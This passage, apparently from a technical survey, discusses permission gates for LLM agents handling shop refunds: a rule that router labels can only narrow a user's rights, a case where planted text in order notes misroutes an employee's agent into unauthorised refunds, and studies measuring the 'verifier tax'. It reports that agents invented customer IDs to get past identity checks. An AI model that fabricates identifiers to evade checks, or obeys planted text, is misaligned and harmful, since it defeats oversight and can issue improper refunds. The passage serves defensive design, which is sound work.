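Let P(u) be the set of calls that user u may cause, given the login and the shop's records, and let L(ℓ) be the calls that belong to label ℓ. For a message x with the router's label r(x):

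allowed(u, x) = P(u) ∩ L(r(x))

This set is always part of P(u), whatever the message contains and however badly the router performs, so an attacker cannot gain access to anything beyond P(u) by changing the wording of a message. This guarantee doesn't depend on the router's error rate or on future messages resembling past ones.

| Logged in as | Request | Router's label | Label can add rights | Label can only narrow |
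|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | laptop, not eligible | staff override (wrong) | refund paid | blocked |
| Customer | kettle, eligible | refund | refund paid | refund paid |
| Customer | kettle, eligible | order question (wrong) | blocked | blocked |
| Employee | approved refund | staff override | refund paid | refund paid |

As the third row shows, a wrong label can still deny customers something they are entitled to, so the shop needs to give them a way to correct the label.

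The argument for this rule rests on logic, since none of the studies described here tested a router whose labels could only narrow permissions. However, three of the designs follow a similar principle. In LeanGuard, a broad permit cannot override a requirement that the call fails to meet. In Sapien, a language-model judge can only tighten a policy. In the profiles that Copty and colleagues build, a developer's configuration cannot authorise what the organisation prohibits.

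The limit is useful only if P(u) is small. If P(u) listed only tool names, `issue_refund` would be in every customer's set and the rule would not protect the laptop. P(u) has to contain specific calls, such as "refund £30 for this kettle to the card that paid for it". Praetor's lists of exact values for sensitive arguments serve a similar purpose. Employees are a greater risk because they have wider rights. If planted text in an order's notes misroutes an employee's session, the agent could refund any order that the employee may refund. Requiring a recorded approval for each order also reduces that risk. The rule does not protect against someone who logs in with a former partner's password.

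**Uncertain requests.** When the router is unsure, the shop can send the request to the least permissive state and have the agent ask a question or fetch an employee. Suppose the original machine is still in use, a false override costs £900, and wrongly holding back a genuine one costs £10 in staff time. If p is the probability that the override is genuine, opening the refund state makes sense only if:

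(1 − p) × 900 < p × 10, which means p > 98.9%

A router that picks the most likely label could open the state at a probability of 51%. This calculation, too, has not been tested. It helps with honest but unclear messages, for which the shop can estimate p from past cases. It does not help much against an attacker, who will look for wording that makes the router confident. There may also be no single least permissive state. If one state allows refunds and another allows changes of address, neither is stricter than the other, and the shop needs a separate state that allows only the actions both allow.

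### What blocking costs

All these designs block more calls, and a blocked agent may not finish its task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this cost on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One version of the agent acted directly. Two others had a planner, an actor and a verifier, with the same language model in all three roles. In the strictest version, the verifier also had the company's rules in its prompt. The study covered 2,970 sessions and divided the completed tasks into two groups:

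tasks completed = completed within the rules + completed while breaking a rule

In most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks within the rules. Among sessions with at least one blocked action, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 21%. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead the researchers called the "verifier tax". Many violations came from agents that made up a customer ID to get past the identity check.

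*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey, uses the term more broadly, for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. According to the survey, the verifier stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions and also blocked the invented numbers, so the agents kept inventing new ones and never finished. The original study's methods section, however, measures how many sessions contained at least one rejection, and its introduction gives the 94% as a share of sessions. After three rejections in one turn, the system stopped blocking and accepted the agent's last proposal so that the session could continue.

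The study is weak evidence about the downsides of a strict gate because it tested a language model's judgment and let some rejected calls run. A gate that looked up each identification number in the customer database would have caught the invented ones. The survey gives the finding its lowest grade of certainty because the finding rests on one unreplicated study. The survey suggests that agents do badly after a block because their training contained few such situations, but it calls this an untested hypothesis.

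Results for fixed gates are less discouraging. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports one case where small programs that check a call's arguments and the database made agents safer and more successful. The calls they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. LeanGuard had almost no effect on the overall success rate on τ²-bench when it told the agent which rule a call had broken, but success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when it reported only that the call had not run.

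With that explanation, agents repeated blocked calls less often. They later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of blocked actions, compared with 5.5% without the explanation. Both figures are low partly because many of the actions were forbidden in any form. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for permitted versions of 252 recorded calls that had failed because of their arguments. It found one for 88 of them, and in 64 cases the correction was to refund the original payment method. The shop could offer that option to a customer who demands a refund to a PayPal account. The search has run only on recordings, so its effect on live sessions is unknown.

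An agent recovers more easily from a block when there is another way to do the task. On Toolathlon's long tasks, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's blocks within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 31% of the blocks, because most of them stopped the one action the task required.

The largest loss, LeanGuard's on DTap, occurred mainly because nobody had issued the permissions the gate required. With the gate, agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks that they had completed without it. In 992 of these, the first action the gate blocked was registering a patient, and in another 810 it was a change that the session had no authority or approval to make. The shop would have the same problem if its managers kept approving refunds by telephone without recording the approvals, because the gate would block all of those refunds.
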